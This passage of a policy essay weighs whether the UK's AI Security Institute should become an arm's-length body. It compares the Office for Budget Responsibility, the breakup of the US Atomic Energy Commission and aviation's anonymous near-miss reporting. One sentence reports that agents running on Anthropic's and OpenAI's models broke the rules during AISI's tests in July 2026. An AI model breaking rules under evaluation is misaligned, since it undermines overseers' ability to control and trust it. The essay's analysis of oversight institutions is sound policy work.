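Britain already has an arm's-length body whose findings can embarrass ministers, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which forecasts the economy and the public finances. Like AISI, it gives expert judgements that others can ignore, and it began inside a ministry. The chancellor set up an interim version in the Treasury in May 2010, and within two months critics accused it of releasing employment forecasts early to help the prime minister in the Commons.

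The Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 requires the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) to produce forecasts at least twice a year and gives it "complete discretion" over how it does its work. The chancellor needs the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss the chair. The OBR still gets its funding from the Treasury.

The Act also gives the OBR a right to any government information that it reasonably needs, and requires an outsider to review its work at least once every five years. Kevin Page, a former head of Canada's parliamentary budget office, did the first review in 2014, and the OECD did another in 2020. AISI has no such obligation. If it did, an outside scientist would examine its methods regularly, even when nothing had gone wrong.

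The OBR's history also shows how a government can get around such a law. In September 2022 the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced large tax cuts without asking for a forecast. The OBR had offered to prepare one but could not publish it unless he asked. Investors reacted badly, and the missing forecast made them more suspicious. In 2024 Parliament passed a second Act that lets the OBR publish its own assessment when a government announces very large measures without a forecast.

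The OBR's right to information also had a gap, because it could only demand figures it knew about. In 2024 the OBR found that the Treasury had not told it about £9.5 billion of pressure on departments' budgets before its March forecast.

The most recent test came on 26 November 2025, when the OBR's forecast became available online nearly an hour before the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, began her Budget speech, because outsiders could guess its web address. The OBR's non-executive members, who oversee its management, investigated with help from a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre. They reported on 1 December that someone had also opened an earlier forecast before its release. Richard Hughes, the chair, resigned the same day.

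By the three tests, accountability worked very well here. MPs and the public learned what had gone wrong, got an explanation within five days and saw the person in charge leave. By comparison, when agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models broke the rules during AISI's tests in July 2026, AISI investigated the incident itself and was still discussing the scope of an outside review when it published its account. The OBR was quicker partly because the Act had already given it overseers who did not run it from day to day.

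Three days before he resigned, Hughes sent the Treasury Committee a list of the forecasts the OBR had given the Treasury that autumn. The list suggested that the public finances had been in better shape than Reeves had implied, and opponents accused her of misleading the public, which she denied. There is no evidence that ministers used the early release to get rid of him. But although the law protects a chair from dismissal, it can't do much for one who makes a serious mistake just after annoying the government.

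The OBR is an encouraging precedent for AISI, but its right to information covers only government departments. A similar right would help AISI find out how the health service uses a chatbot, but would not give it access to a US company's unreleased model. That would require duties on companies, and the US government could still obstruct access.

### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

The American precedent concerns the danger of making one body responsible for both promotion and safety. In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission to develop a civilian nuclear industry and to regulate it. The commission had the country's best nuclear experts, and few people outside it knew enough to contradict them.

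In the mid-1960s the commission's scientists updated a study of what a severe reactor accident could do. The results were worse than the original study's, and the commission did not publish them. Outsiders obtained them only in 1973. At public hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own experts described doubts about emergency cooling systems that their superiors had played down.

Congress abolished the commission in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and another agency, later part of the Department of Energy, took over research and promotion. The NRC has five members, whom the president appoints for fixed terms with the Senate's consent. Congress also gave it a research office so that it would not have to rely entirely on the promoters for evidence. An AI regulator would need a similar office if AISI stayed in the Cabinet Office.

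The split did not change attitudes quickly. Most of the NRC's first staff came from the old commission. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found traces of the old promotional outlook at the NRC and concluded that the agency, as it then was, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety. It recommended replacing the NRC's five members with a single head, because nobody seemed to be in charge.

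Later critics made the opposite complaint, that an agency responsible only for safety becomes too cautious because it takes the blame for accidents but gets no credit for cheap electricity. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. An AI regulator would face the same pressure to be cautious, so supporters of a separate body should expect complaints about delayed products.

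The NRC's protection has also proved weaker than it looked. The law lets the president remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but President Trump dismissed one, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025 without giving such a reason. His administration argued that presidents may remove the heads of such agencies at will. A fixed term for CAISI's director might therefore offer little protection. A legal duty to publish would probably be more useful, because outsiders can see when an agency misses a deadline.

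AISI and CAISI work in a setting similar to the Atomic Energy Commission's, though they don't promote AI the way it promoted reactors. AISI shares a department with the people in charge of AI adoption, and NIST describes CAISI's purpose as both "harnessing and securing" commercial systems. The nuclear case suggests that accurate reports left unpublished are a greater danger than false ones.

### The case for leaving them where they are

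Distance from ministers can mean less influence on them. AISI says it combines "the authority of government" with the agility of the private sector, and Burnham read out its warning the day after the date on the letter. An arm's-length body might have published the same warning in a report that few ministers read. In a similar argument in Washington, critics of the center's informal ties to the White House fear that officials there could mute its findings to please the industry, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

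The OBR's example suggests that a law can give a body influence as well as independence from ministers. Chancellors pay attention to the OBR's forecasts because the law makes them part of every Budget, and Kwarteng's attempt to do without one went badly. Parliament could similarly require ministers to reply in public to a serious warning from AISI within a month. This duty would bring AISI less prestige than a prime minister's personal interest, but it would survive a change of prime minister.

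Hiring is a more practical worry. A separate body would need its own lawyers, accountants and security staff, and good candidates might hesitate to join AISI during the move, while its pay and pensions were uncertain. In the longer run, independence could make hiring easier. ARIA, which has its own Act, can set salaries outside normal civil-service limits, and some scientists would prefer an employer that a minister can't redirect. AISI has also just changed departments, so staying inside government did not protect it from disruption.

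The strongest argument against making AISI a regulator is that companies would tell it less. Aviation had the same problem in the 1970s, when the American regulator asked pilots to report their own near misses but many did not trust the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA, which can't punish pilots, has collected the reports and removed the names before sharing them.

This supports the business committee's choice of a separate regulator, though the comparison is imperfect because so few companies make these models that AISI could not hide which one had made a given model. If AISI had to pass every finding to the regulator, companies would soon treat the two bodies as one. If it could keep findings to itself, the regulator might approve a model that AISI knew to be dangerous. A workable rule might let AISI discuss ordinary faults with the company in confidence but require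 it to report anything above a threshold that Parliament had approved.

New powers also cost money to use. Several existing regulators told the human rights committee that they lacked resources more than statutory powers, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. If Congress made the American center evaluate every leading model on its present budget, for example, the center might do many shallow tests instead of a few good ones.

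A statute can also become outdated. A law written in 2023 might have listed chemical weapons and cyberattacks but left out AI that builds its own successors, which was the main subject of AISI's letter three years later. Parliament could avoid this by defining the task broadly, as it did for the OBR, which must examine the sustainability of the public finances but chooses its own methods. A minister who wanted AISI to stop studying a risk would then have to ask Parliament to change the law and explain why.
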